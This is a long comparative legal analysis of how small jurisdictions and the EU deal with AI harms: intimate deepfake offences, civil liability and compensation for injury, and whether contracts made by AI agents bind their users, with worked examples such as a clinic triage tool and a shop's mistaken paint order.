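New Zealand law only partly covers intimate deepfakes. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 makes it an offence to post something online that is intended to cause, and does cause, serious emotional distress. A court can also order the post's removal. But a sender who claims the image was a joke may escape conviction, because the prosecution has to prove intent. Sharing an "intimate visual recording" without consent is a separate offence that requires no proof of intent to harm, so it would suit deepfakes much better. However, the definition of such a recording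 assumes that someone recorded a real person in a private situation. A deepfake shows something that never happened, so it is doubtful at best whether the offence applies.

*Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reports that a bill from the MP Laura McClure would extend the definition to AI-manipulated images and videos made without the person's consent. The bill had not become law by late July 2026. It shows that a useful amendment can be small, because changing one definition would bring these images under offences that police, prosecutors and judges already know how to use.

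Data-protection law on the Isle of Man gives the victim some help, but it does not apply to purely personal activities, so it would not cover someone who made the image and kept it. If the person published the image online, the victim could demand its erasure and complain to the Information Commissioner, whose powers are better suited to dealing with companies than with a former partner. Manx criminal law is much more effective if the police can identify the sender, because the Act of 2021 already covers the sharing of such images.

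Kazakhstan's AI law requires anyone who distributes a deepfake to label it, but a sender could comply and still humiliate the victim just as much. The law's ban on AI systems that produce illegal content may help. If the app's purpose is to make images that Kazakh law prohibits, the ban applies to its suppliers, whom an offence of sharing images might not reach. This is the only way the AI law could do better than the Manx or New Zealand offences, and most suppliers of such apps are likely to be abroad. The victim's own claim would still come from other legislation, such as the Civil Code's protection of a person's image.

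A comparison of criminal laws supports amending existing law. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that a range of jurisdictions punish distributing sexual deepfakes and that a smaller but growing number also punish making or requesting them. Some base the new offences on lack of consent, so prosecutors do not have to prove a motive. In England and Wales, for example, it is now a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief in it. South Korea punishes creating the images with up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching them with up to three. Australia made transmitting them a federal offence, and the state of Victoria punishes both production and distribution.

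Bailie also found that legislators fit these offences into their own country's wider criminal law, so a small parliament would be unwise to copy another's wording without checking how it fits. For this harm, the briefing is more systematic than most evidence on gaps in AI law because it compares legal systems on the same questions. It covers offences and maximum sentences, but not convictions or how long images take to remove, so it is better evidence that a duty exists than that anyone enforces it.

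### The UK committee's finding

The most detailed official criticism of relying on existing law comes from a much larger country. In July 2025 the UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights began to examine whether existing law protects people's rights when others use AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that the law is "patchy and confused" and that some people harmed by AI will be unable to obtain redress.

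The committee found all three kinds of failure. There is a gap before a system reaches the market, because regulators cannot test AI systems or block their release. The government's AI Security Institute can examine the most capable models only if their developers agree. It is also unclear who is liable when several companies have helped to build a system. Even where the rules are clear, regulators struggle to enforce them. According to Computer Weekly, at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI but none is dedicated to it, and the equality, data-protection and communications regulators were among the witnesses at a February 2026 hearing. The hearing pointed to a need for more funding and closer cooperation between regulators.

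The strongest argument for a dedicated law concerns who is responsible for preventing harm. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), existing laws apply to AI mainly when someone puts a system to use, so responsibility falls on the deployer. But the developer is often better able to prevent the harm and has the bargaining power to pass liability on to the deployer. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software can check whether doctors use it properly but may be unable to find a flaw in how the software was trained.

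The committee wants a dedicated AI bill that bans the most dangerous uses, requires prior approval for other high-risk ones and creates a single independent regulator. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take care in proportion to their role and the risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including duties on developers and a ban on inferring emotions. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, because having a human present does not make their involvement meaningful. An amendment to data-protection law could make that change without an AI act, and such an amendment would help loan applicants in Kazakhstan and the Isle of Man as much as those in Britain.

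The committee's findings are well-informed judgements based on evidence from experts, campaigners, companies and regulators. Its report does not count how many people had a good complaint but no remedy, and some witnesses already had strong views on policy. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported expert evidence to the inquiry that the government's approach would not deal with harms that AI can spread quickly. The campaign group Privacy International gave evidence and has since joined others in pressing ministers for legislation.

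The finding also applies unevenly to smaller jurisdictions. An island with only a handful of regulators has less trouble coordinating them than a jurisdiction with 13, although some harms on the island may have no regulator. A small government would also struggle to enforce duties on developers, because almost all of them are abroad. Requiring local deployers to obtain evidence of testing before they buy a system may be more useful.

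The UK government had two months to answer the committee, but the deadline passed in November with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Two days after the committee published its findings, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) had quoted a government spokesperson as saying, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

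Ministers next announced measures against different harms. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government would make more use of AI to find weaknesses in its computer systems, plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and consider strengthening a cyber-security bill. None of these measures would tell borrowers why they were refused a loan or make a developer responsible for a biased system.

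In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and called compulsory independent checks before release "counter-productive". EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reported his concern that Britain depends on advanced American systems and that extra rules could make them harder to obtain. Smaller places have more reason to worry, since a developer would lose little by leaving their markets. But the risk comes mainly from rules that would make a developer change or delay its product. New Zealand would not endanger its supply of AI by requiring a lender in Auckland to explain why it refused a loan, or by making it a crime to send a faked sexual image.

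## Compensation when an AI system causes injury or loss

People injured by an AI system usually need money for treatment and lost earnings. A regulator's fine on the company does not compensate them, so they have to bring a claim under the general law of civil liability, which most dedicated AI laws leave unchanged.

### Fault, strict liability and defective products

Most legal systems start from fault liability, under which people who cause harm pay for it only if they did something wrong, usually by being careless. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. Legislators and courts reserve strict liability mainly for things that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as nuclear power plants and, in many countries, motor vehicles. In Estonia, someone who is strictly liable can avoid paying only by proving force majeure, an outside event that they could not reasonably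 have foreseen or prevented.

Product liability is a form of strict liability for manufacturers. The claimant has to show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. How carefully the manufacturer worked is normally irrelevant.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under fault liability, a claimant usually has to prove wrongful conduct, fault and causation, as well as the harm itself.

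Conduct is wrongful if it breaks a statute or falls short of what the law expects of a careful person in the same position. Courts can draw on decades of practice to judge surgeons and lorry drivers. There is much less agreement on how much testing a language model needs before its release, or how often a shop should check its chatbot's answers. If several companies are involved, each may show that it did its own part in the normal way.

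Fault means that the defendant intended the harm or should have foreseen and prevented it. Developers know that a model will sometimes give wrong answers, but they rarely know which answer will be wrong or whom it will hurt. Deployers know who is at risk but usually cannot inspect how the model works.

To prove causation, the claimant has to connect a particular careless act or omission to a particular output. With ordinary software, an expert can often find the faulty line of code and run the program again. A large model has no such line, it may answer the same question differently the next day, and its provider may have replaced it by the time of the trial. If an employee acted on the output, the developer can argue that the employee caused the harm.

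Courts in common-law jurisdictions such as the Isle of Man and New Zealand can order the parties to a case to disclose relevant documents. This helps a claimant suing a local hospital or bank, but much less one suing a foreign company that stays out of the proceedings.

### Damage claims in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI law leaves compensation to the Civil Code, which, according to Khamidullina and Greshnikov, has no special rules on damage caused by AI systems acting autonomously. They expect courts to apply the general rules on civil wrongs by analogy. Under those rules, they think it is virtually impossible to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when the harm came from multi-layered machine learning.

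Article 917 of the Civil Code releases people who caused harm if they prove that they were not to blame, which puts much of the burden of proof on the defendant. But claimants still have to show who caused the harm and through what unlawful conduct, and opaque software and long supply chains cause the most trouble here. The code also has no-fault rules for dangerous activities and defective goods. Its drafters had vehicles, factories and ordinary products in mind, and it is unsettled whether either rule covers AI systems.

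Someone injured in Almaty therefore has much the same problem as someone injured in Douglas, where there is no AI law. Among other dedicated laws, neither Taiwan's nor Colorado's gives injured people a claim, and El Salvador's can make a claim harder to win because it protects developers. *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* (Luik and Kinkar, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act does not deal with compensation for damage either.

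A dedicated law can still help claimants indirectly. If an owner in Kazakhstan skipped the yearly risk update that the AI law requires, the claimant can rely on that breach instead of arguing about what a careful owner would have done. Khamidullina and Greshnikov warn that a company without documentation and operating logs may struggle to defend itself. Their examples of conduct that could put an owner at fault include using a consumer chatbot to score borrowers and refusing to have a human oversee the system.

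A proposal by two lawyers would make developers strictly liable for faults in a system's design, including bias and missing safeguards. Claimants would then not have to prove that a programmer was careless. But many developers have no assets in the country.

### Estonia's attribution rule

In 2019, Estonia's AI Taskforce proposed treating an AI system's acts as those of its user. The rule would also cover contracts that software makes, but it would matter most to people who have suffered damage, because they would know whom to sue and the defendant would usually be local.

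The proposal is clearest for public bodies. If an authority had not done enough, before and during use, to make sure that its system worked properly, the law would treat the damage as if the authority had wrongfully caused it. For private users, the taskforce did not settle whether attribution also covers fault. Suppose a company carefully chose and monitored a system that then made a bad mistake. The company pays if a court judges the system's act as it would an employee's, but the claimant may get nothing if the court considers only whether the company was careless.

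Strict liability would resolve that question in the claimant's favour. The taskforce suggested considering it for especially sensitive uses, such as medical software and service robots, at least where they could cause death or lasting injury. Users would carry voluntary or compulsory insurance and could pass on part of the cost to developers and manufacturers. For other uses, the taskforce preferred to let judges decide case by case whether a use was dangerous enough to warrant strict liability.

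### The EU's revised product rules

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on compensation. Each member state has to write an EU directive's rules into its own law. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault liability but made fault claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about an AI system, and could have presumed that a company's fault led to what the system did unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal. Luik and Kinkar say it failed because member states' liability laws differ so much.

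The other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. It replaces a 1985 directive that covered physical goods but left unclear whether it applied to software. The EU has therefore changed compensation for harm from AI mainly by updating an old and largely technology-neutral law, separate from the AI Act.

The law firm Wolf Theiss sets out the main changes in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Software and AI systems now count as products, although free open-source software generally does not. Courts can consider a product's cybersecurity, updates and ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of data not used for work. According to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Jones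 Day, the directive also removes the €500 threshold for property damage and the caps on compensation for personal injury.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the new rules make this easier. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

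Jones Day notes that the directive does not define terms such as "excessive difficulty". Small countries will probably have to wait for the EU's Court of Justice to interpret them. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence, as Finland's draft law does. For AI, that choice could matter more than most others, because developers often cannot explain why a model fails.

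Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The applicant whose car loan an AI system refused would still need another legal basis, which in the EU is usually national law, as Mondaq's *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains.

### How small member states have transposed the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had done so by June, and ten others, including Lithuania but not Estonia or Malta, had published drafts. Latvia had a draft by late July. Its explanatory note, the Cabinet of Ministers' *Anotācija (ex-ante) 26-TA-668*, says that the directive requires so many changes that Latvia has to reissue its existing act on defective goods and services.

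Croatia chose to amend its general Obligations Act and held a public consultation on the draft in February and March. Lithuania's draft departs from the directive's wording, although the directive is meant to produce the same rules in every member state. The draft omits "medically recognised" before psychological harm, which could allow more claims, and borrows a definition of data from another EU law, which could allow fewer.

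A state that transposes the directive late leaves its residents worse off, because an injured person generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. The old rules continue to cover products that went on sale before the changeover, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The published directive applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which left a gap for products that went on sale that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026), a correction circulated in April, changes the date to 8 December.

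Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area, are also likely to come under the directive. The Isle of Man, the Cayman Islands and Kazakhstan will not, but they could copy it.

### A clinic's triage tool

Suppose a woman with chest pain describes her symptoms to a private clinic's triage tool, which decides how soon each patient sees a doctor. The tool marks her as non-urgent. She waits six hours and has a heart attack that leaves her unable to work. A local software firm, the integrator, built the tool on a language model that it rents from a provider on another continent.

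Under ordinary fault rules, she would sue the clinic first because it owed her a duty of care and is probably insured. She has a good case if the clinic did not test the tool or had no nurse watching the queue. If it took both precautions and reasonably trusted the tool, she may lose, even though a nurse who made the same decision would have been negligent. To win against the integrator, she would have to find a specific mistake, such as a setting that gave too little weight to symptoms more common in women. The provider could reply that its terms prohibited medical use, or that it could not have foreseen this error.

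Under user attribution, the tool's decision counts as the clinic's. A medical expert can compare it with what a competent nurse would have decided from the same symptoms, without examining the software. If it falls short, the clinic pays, unless the court also requires proof that the clinic itself was careless. The clinic can then try to recover the money from its suppliers, but its chances depend on its contracts with them.

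In an EU country that has transposed the directive, the integrator is the manufacturer of the tool, and the provider may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The patient can claim the full amount from either. If the integrator withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The clinic is not normally liable under these rules. However, according to the text published by the European Union, a business that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital whose staff built the tool could be liable.

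Whichever rule applies, the patient also faces the medical question of how much of the damage to her heart, if any, would have happened even with prompt treatment. The directive's presumptions may help her with this question, but attribution does not.

If the provider has no assets in the patient's country, a judgment against it is worth little unless a court in its home country will enforce it, and the cost of finding out may exceed the compensation. The loss falls on someone closer:

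| Rule | Who pays if the claim succeeds | When the patient bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Clinic or integrator, whichever was careless | Both were careful, or she cannot prove otherwise |
| User attribution | Clinic or its insurer | The clinic is insolvent and uninsured, or the court requires proof of its own fault |
| Revised EU product liability | Integrator or its insurer | The integrator is insolvent and uninsured, or she cannot establish a defect |

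The EU's rules work less well if there is no integrator. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, Conventus Law explains, liability passes to the importer or, if there is none, to the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Next is a fulfilment service provider, which the directive defines as a business offering at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Software that a clinic uses over the internet needs none of these services and may have no importer. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month, but a clinic that subscribes on the provider's website has no distributor. If the provider has not appointed a representative, there may be nobody in the EU who is liable for the product, and the patient would have to rely on a fault claim against the clinic.

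Smaller jurisdictions outside the EU could avoid this gap by making the deployer liable to the patient whenever no manufacturer or importer is within reach of the local courts. A clinic would then have a strong reason to buy from suppliers with a local presence or to demand proof of insurance. It might also reject a tool that would have helped most of its patients.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance protects an injured person when the defendant is liable but has no money, but it does much less when nobody is liable. Luik and Kinkar, who discuss compulsory insurance for driverless cars, stress that a liability insurer owes no more than the person it insures. If the careful clinic in the example is not liable, neither is its insurer. They expect the scientific-knowledge defence to protect many manufacturers of driverless cars, so compulsory cover for manufacturers would often pay nothing.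 They also expect the law in most countries to excuse a driver when a hacker caused the crash, so ordinary motor cover would often pay nothing for those crashes.

Luik and Kinkar want to change liability and insurance together. Under their proposal, motor insurers would pay victims of driverless cars as they pay other crash victims, even if the cause was a hacker or an undiscoverable defect, and would then seek repayment from whoever was ultimately responsible. An operator, such as someone who controls the car through an app, would be liable in the same way as a driver. Luik and Kinkar oppose separate compulsory policies for cyberattacks and manufacturers, because owners would need several contracts and victims would have to work out which one applied.

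The same approach could work in a small jurisdiction wherever compulsory insurance already exists. Without an AI act, a health regulator could still require clinics, as a condition of their licence, to have malpractice insurance that covers decisions by AI tools. Patients would also benefit from a right to claim directly from the insurer, which the EU guarantees only for motor insurance. Lithuania gives people this right for all liability insurance, but Latvia limits it to motor insurance.

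Compulsory insurance also depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover. They have few AI claims on which to base prices, and Jones Day reports that they are already tightening conditions in response to the EU's new product rules. If a territory requires insurance that no insurer offers at a reasonable price, it in effect bans the AI systems that need it. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for damage from AI systems, but the Commission's later proposals did not include it.

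### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. At least 27 countries compensate vaccine injuries through such schemes, according to Luik and Kinkar, and Québec and several other Canadian provinces use no-fault insurance for road accidents. Luik and Kinkar reject the idea for driverless cars, partly because a victim's compensation would depend on whether a computer or a person had been driving. They also argue that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost.

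New Zealand's accident compensation scheme avoids the first problem because it covers most accidental injuries, however they happen. The scheme, which dates from 1974 and is funded by levies and taxes, pays for treatment and up to 80 per cent of lost earnings. In return, people generally cannot sue for compensation for injuries it covers. In medical care, it covers injuries caused by a failure to treat someone in time or by equipment failure. The woman with chest pain would have a good claim without proving anything about the software, although she would still have to show that the delay had injured her.

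This protection also has gaps. The scheme does not cover an injury caused solely by a decision about how to allocate resources, so the patient might get nothing if the real reason for her wait was a shortage of doctors. A registered health professional must also give or direct the treatment, so someone who stays in bed with chest pain on a general chatbot's advice would probably have no claim for a treatment injury. The scheme also excludes financial losses without an injury, such as savings lost through an AI system's bad advice.

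The argument about risk-taking applies more to companies than to patients, who do not want to be injured. Because New Zealanders generally cannot sue for these injuries, a foreign provider whose model caused one would usually pay no compensation, and local employers, workers and taxpayers would bear the cost. New Zealand's scheme therefore needs regulators who can make clinics stop using unsafe tools. The scheme is also expensive to copy. In a territory of 85,000 people, a few young patients who need lifelong care could use up a large part of a fund's income, unless the fund bought its own insurance.

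A fund of last resort would cost less. The revised EU directive allows member states to compensate people through such schemes when nobody is liable under its rules or the liable company is insolvent. A small jurisdiction could do the same for serious injuries, funded by a levy on organisations that use AI in medicine or transport, and leave all other claims to the courts.

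## AI agents that buy, sell and sign for people

When an AI agent places an order, contract law determines whether its user has to pay. Every smaller jurisdiction already has contract law, and dedicated AI laws mostly don't change it, so contracts are a good test of how far existing commercial law can cover AI agents.

### What a contract needs

In common-law systems, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance of the same terms, something of value from each side and an intention to be legally bound. Civil-law systems such as Kazakhstan's do not require an exchange of value, but they require matching declarations of will. Fu points out in *Algorithmic Contracts* that forming a contract traditionally involved human thought, with one person making an offer and another considering it and deciding to accept.

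Courts avoid much of the difficulty by judging intention from how a reasonable person would understand someone's words and conduct, so a shopkeeper who signs an order form without reading it usually has to honour it. In *Digital Assets Reform Project*, a consultation paper for the Jersey Law Commission, German (2024) says the same is true in Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation. But German warns that the island's contract law has different sources from England's, so Jersey cannot assume that English answers on automated contracts will fit.

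In law, a person who buys something for someone else is an agent. The purchase binds the person they act for if that person gave the agent authority or led the seller to believe the agent had it. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because software is not a person and cannot hold authority. The law therefore needs another way to connect an AI agent's messages to its user.

### Automated messages in older statutes

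Since the 1990s, electronic-transactions statutes have linked what software does to the person it acts for. In 1996 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws for states to copy, adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Under Article 13, a message counts as the sender's own if it came from a system that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, had programmed to run automatically. UNCITRAL counts legislation based on or influenced by this model law in 171 jurisdictions across 88 states. A 2005 UN convention added that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did.

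Smaller jurisdictions have taken up these texts unevenly. UNCITRAL's September status overview (2026) lists New Zealand among those that have enacted the 1996 model law, but lists neither the model law nor the convention for Kazakhstan. In 2024, Jersey consulted on whether the island needs to recognise an "electronic agent".

Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, amended its law most recently. Its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* received the president's assent on 25 May and starts on a date that the government will fix by proclamation. Under section 14B, a contract between software and a person, or between two pieces of software, cannot be challenged solely because nobody reviewed each step. Under section 14C, people who make a typing error while dealing with another party's automated system, and get no chance to correct it, can withdraw the mistaken part. They must report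 the error as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods.

The law on signatures is less settled. Under the Mauritian act, an electronic signature must identify the signer and indicate the signer's intention regarding the document. If an AI agent signs a lease its user has never seen, the signature can easily identify the user, but it is less clear that it indicates the user's intention. Section 14B does not directly resolve this, because it concerns the validity of the contract and not the requirements for a signature. The question matters most for documents that must be signed to have legal effect, which in many places include guarantees and transfers of land.

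### *Quoine v B2C2*

The leading judgment on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which its own program placed most of the orders. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. With few orders left, the exchange's system treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

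The only offers to sell ether left on the exchange, Quoine, were priced far above the market rate. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. He had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use if the market was empty. On 19 April Quoine carried out 13 trades at or just below that price, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

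Under Quoine's terms, filled orders were irreversible, and the court found nothing in the terms that let the exchange cancel the trades. Quoine also argued that a mistake by the two customers had cancelled the contracts. In general, a mistake by one side does this only if the other side knew about it, or in some cases ought to have known and took unfair advantage. But no human on either side had agreed to these trades.

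Four of the five judges looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so its actions reflected what he had built. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The majority considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, whereas the trial judge had considered only the time of writing. Boonen had no such knowledge. The judges also decided that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of a sale. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract, although B2C2 lost a separate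 claim for breach of trust.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong, instead of examining the programmer's state of mind long before the trades. The trades were made at 250 times the market price, so he thought such a trader plainly would have, and he would have let the trades be undone.

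The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, because nobody can reopen a deal merely because it looks strange afterwards. Mance's rule gives a fairer result in this case, but it would be harder to apply if the price were only twice the usual one.

### Agents that their makers cannot predict

The majority's answer depends on the kind of program B2C2 used. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the programmer's knowledge was relevant because such a program generally does only what its programmer told it to do. Boonen could tell the court why he chose 10 bitcoin, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the price that a customer's agent offers for a pallet of paint.

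Predictability matters more here than determinism. Some language models can be set to always give the same answer to the same prompt, which would meet half of the court's definition. But their makers still cannot predict the answer by reading the code, so asking what they knew about a particular contract would reveal nothing.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose state of mind should count instead. If the developer's counts, the mistaken party will almost always lose, because the developer knows nothing about the deal. The user's is a better choice, and the majority's test would still catch a user who tells an agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the seller notices.

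The case is harder when a user asks only for the best price and the agent finds and exploits a pricing error. The agent's log might record that the price is probably a mistake. If an employee had noticed this while placing the order, many courts would treat the employer as knowing it too. Treating the log the same way would be a sensible extension of the majority's approach in *Quoine*, but the decision does not require it. Mance's approach would reach the same result without a search of the log for evidence of knowledge. Singapore's decisions do not bind courts elsewhere, so a court in the Cayman Islands or New Zealand could adopt either approach.

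### The 2024 model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A state can add its ten articles to an existing electronic-transactions statute. The model law, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, whether or not its behaviour is deterministic. It confirms that contracts made by such systems can be valid, including contracts written in computer code or with terms that follow a changing market price.

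Article 7 covers attribution, as the Estonian proposal of 2019 did. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, for example by joining a trading platform with its own rules. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests that judges consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not have to know about each step, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

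This solves a problem with the older rules, which assumed that one of the parties programmed or operated the system. A shop that uses an AI agent rented over the internet to buy stock does neither. Kern's *From Code to Consent* also considers the earlier UN texts inadequate for AI's autonomy. The new law does not regulate the agent's provider, and leaves any claim by the user against the provider to other law.

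Article 8 is optional. It says that the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

This is closer to Mance's dissent than to the majority's test, since what someone ought to have known can be enough. But it does not fully settle a case like *Quoine*, in which nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades. The guide refers to what a reasonable person in the same position would have known, but does not specify whether that person is assumed to be watching. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on the state of mind of people who use automated systems, but dropped it because national laws and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

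Some negotiators of the model law thought Article 8 was unnecessary or even harmful. They argued that existing rules on mistake already cover unexpected results, and that a special rule could interfere with them. It could also let someone escape a bad order because software placed it, even though the same order placed by a person would be binding. Article 8 is also only a default, so a supplier with more bargaining power can exclude it in the contract.

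### Who has enacted it

No state is known to have enacted the 2024 model law by December 2026. The September overview has columns for eleven UNCITRAL model laws, the latest from 2022, but not this one. UNCITRAL's (2026) list of 2025 enactments includes statutes on transferable records, insolvency and electronic commerce in six countries, but none on automated contracting. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because UNCITRAL relies partly on states to report their laws.

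In May 2026, the parliament of Mauritius voted on amendments covering contracts made by programs. This was almost two years after UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, but section 14B follows the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in contracts instead. The amendments confirm that contracts between programs can be valid, which is useful for trade. They do not include a rule on unexpected actions by a program, so judges will have to decide how to treat them, and this is the question that makes AI agents difficult.

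More states may enact UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting as part of a larger package. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 mostly former British territories, many of them very small, published a Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is written like an ordinary statute and aims to help members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the one on automated contracting. UNCITRAL's secretariat is also preparing a single text that combines all its electronic-commerce rules. A May 2026 note describes uptake of the existing texts as uneven (UNCITRAL, 2026).

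For a small jurisdiction, the model law is a carefully drafted and inexpensive amendment, but nobody has tried it. No court decisions show how Article 8 works in practice, so a government that enacts the model law early would have to rely on its own judges and the guide.

### Singapore's guidance and Kazakhstan's scale

Contract law decides who pays after an agent has made a bad deal. Singapore has concentrated on preventing one. On 22 January 2026 the government launched a framework for agents, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority. The announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says that it is for organisations that build their own agents and for those that use other companies' products. It asks them to:

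- choose suitable tasks for agents, and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data;
- decide at which points a human must approve what the agent does;
- test agents before use and restrict them to approved services;
- train the people who use them and tell them what the agents can do.

The ministry gives making a payment as an example of an action that needs care. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. This weakens human approval, because an employee who has clicked "confirm" on 200 correct orders may not read the next one.

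Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company commits no offence by ignoring the framework, and the framework does not cancel an unwanted contract. A court might still consider it when deciding whether a user could reasonably have expected an agent's mistake. The authority says it will update the framework and also plans guidelines on testing agents.

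Kazakhstan grades AI systems by autonomy, though its AI law attaches no duties to the grades. The scale is a poor fit for contracts because an AI agent with a working stop button stays out of the top grade, even though an order it has already sent may bind its user immediately. For the buyer, it matters whether someone can stop an order before the agent sends it, as Singapore's approval points allow, or withdraw it afterwards.

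### A shop that orders too much paint

Suppose a hardware shop owner asks an AI agent to restock white paint. The shop normally buys 20 tins a month at £15 each. The agent orders 20 cases of 100 tins, which comes to £30,000 instead of £300. It also accepts the supplier's standard terms, which rule out returns, charge 5 per cent interest a month on late payments and require disputes to be heard in a foreign court.

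Under ordinary common law, the order binds the shop unless the supplier knew that it was a mistake, or in some places ought to have known. An employee who has sold the shop 20 tins a month for years would probably notice the error. In 1939, an English court refused to let a buyer enforce an offer of hare skins mistakenly priced by the pound, because the buyer must have realised that the seller meant to price them per skin. A new supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the supplier's software accepted the order, a court following the majority in *Quoine* would ask what the software's programmer knew, and the shop would probably lose.

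Even if the shop loses, it may not owe the full £30,000. If it refuses the delivery, the supplier normally has to limit its loss by selling the paint to someone else. But the supplier's terms may be written to prevent this, for example by requiring payment in advance. Those terms are harder to escape than the quantity ordered, because accepting terms without reading them is not the kind of mistake that cancels a contract. Courts in some common-law countries expect businesses to draw attention to unusually harsh terms, but it is unclear how a supplier would do that for an AI agent. Laws against unfair terms also usually protect consumers more than shops.

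Section 14C of the Mauritian act lets a person withdraw an input error made on a website that offered no chance to correct it. A business owner who mistakenly typed an order for 2,000 items into a supplier's website could use this rule, but not if an AI agent had entered the number, because the section protects only a natural person who makes the error. A legislature could extend the rule to agents in one sentence, or require automated sellers to ask for confirmation of orders far above a customer's usual size.

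Under the UN model law, the order is the shop's act, even though it was a surprise, because the shop used the agent to buy paint. If the legislature has also enacted Article 8, the shop may be able to refuse the quantity. It must show that it could not reasonably have expected the mistake, which is harder if the agent has confused cases with tins before or the owner set no spending limit. It must also show that the supplier should have realised the shop did not expect the order. The shop is unlikely to escape the harsh terms this way, since suppliers expect customers to accept their standard terms. If those terms exclude Article 8, the shop could argue that it did not expect its agent to accept the exclusion either, but the model law does not clearly resolve that argument.

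A dedicated AI law changes little. If the shop were in Almaty, Kazakhstan's AI law might require it to manage the agent's risks, provided that it counted as the system's holder and not just a user. But that law has no rule on when an agent's order binds a buyer, so the Civil Code would decide. The shop or the agent's provider could be fined for breaking an AI law, but that would not release the shop from the contract.

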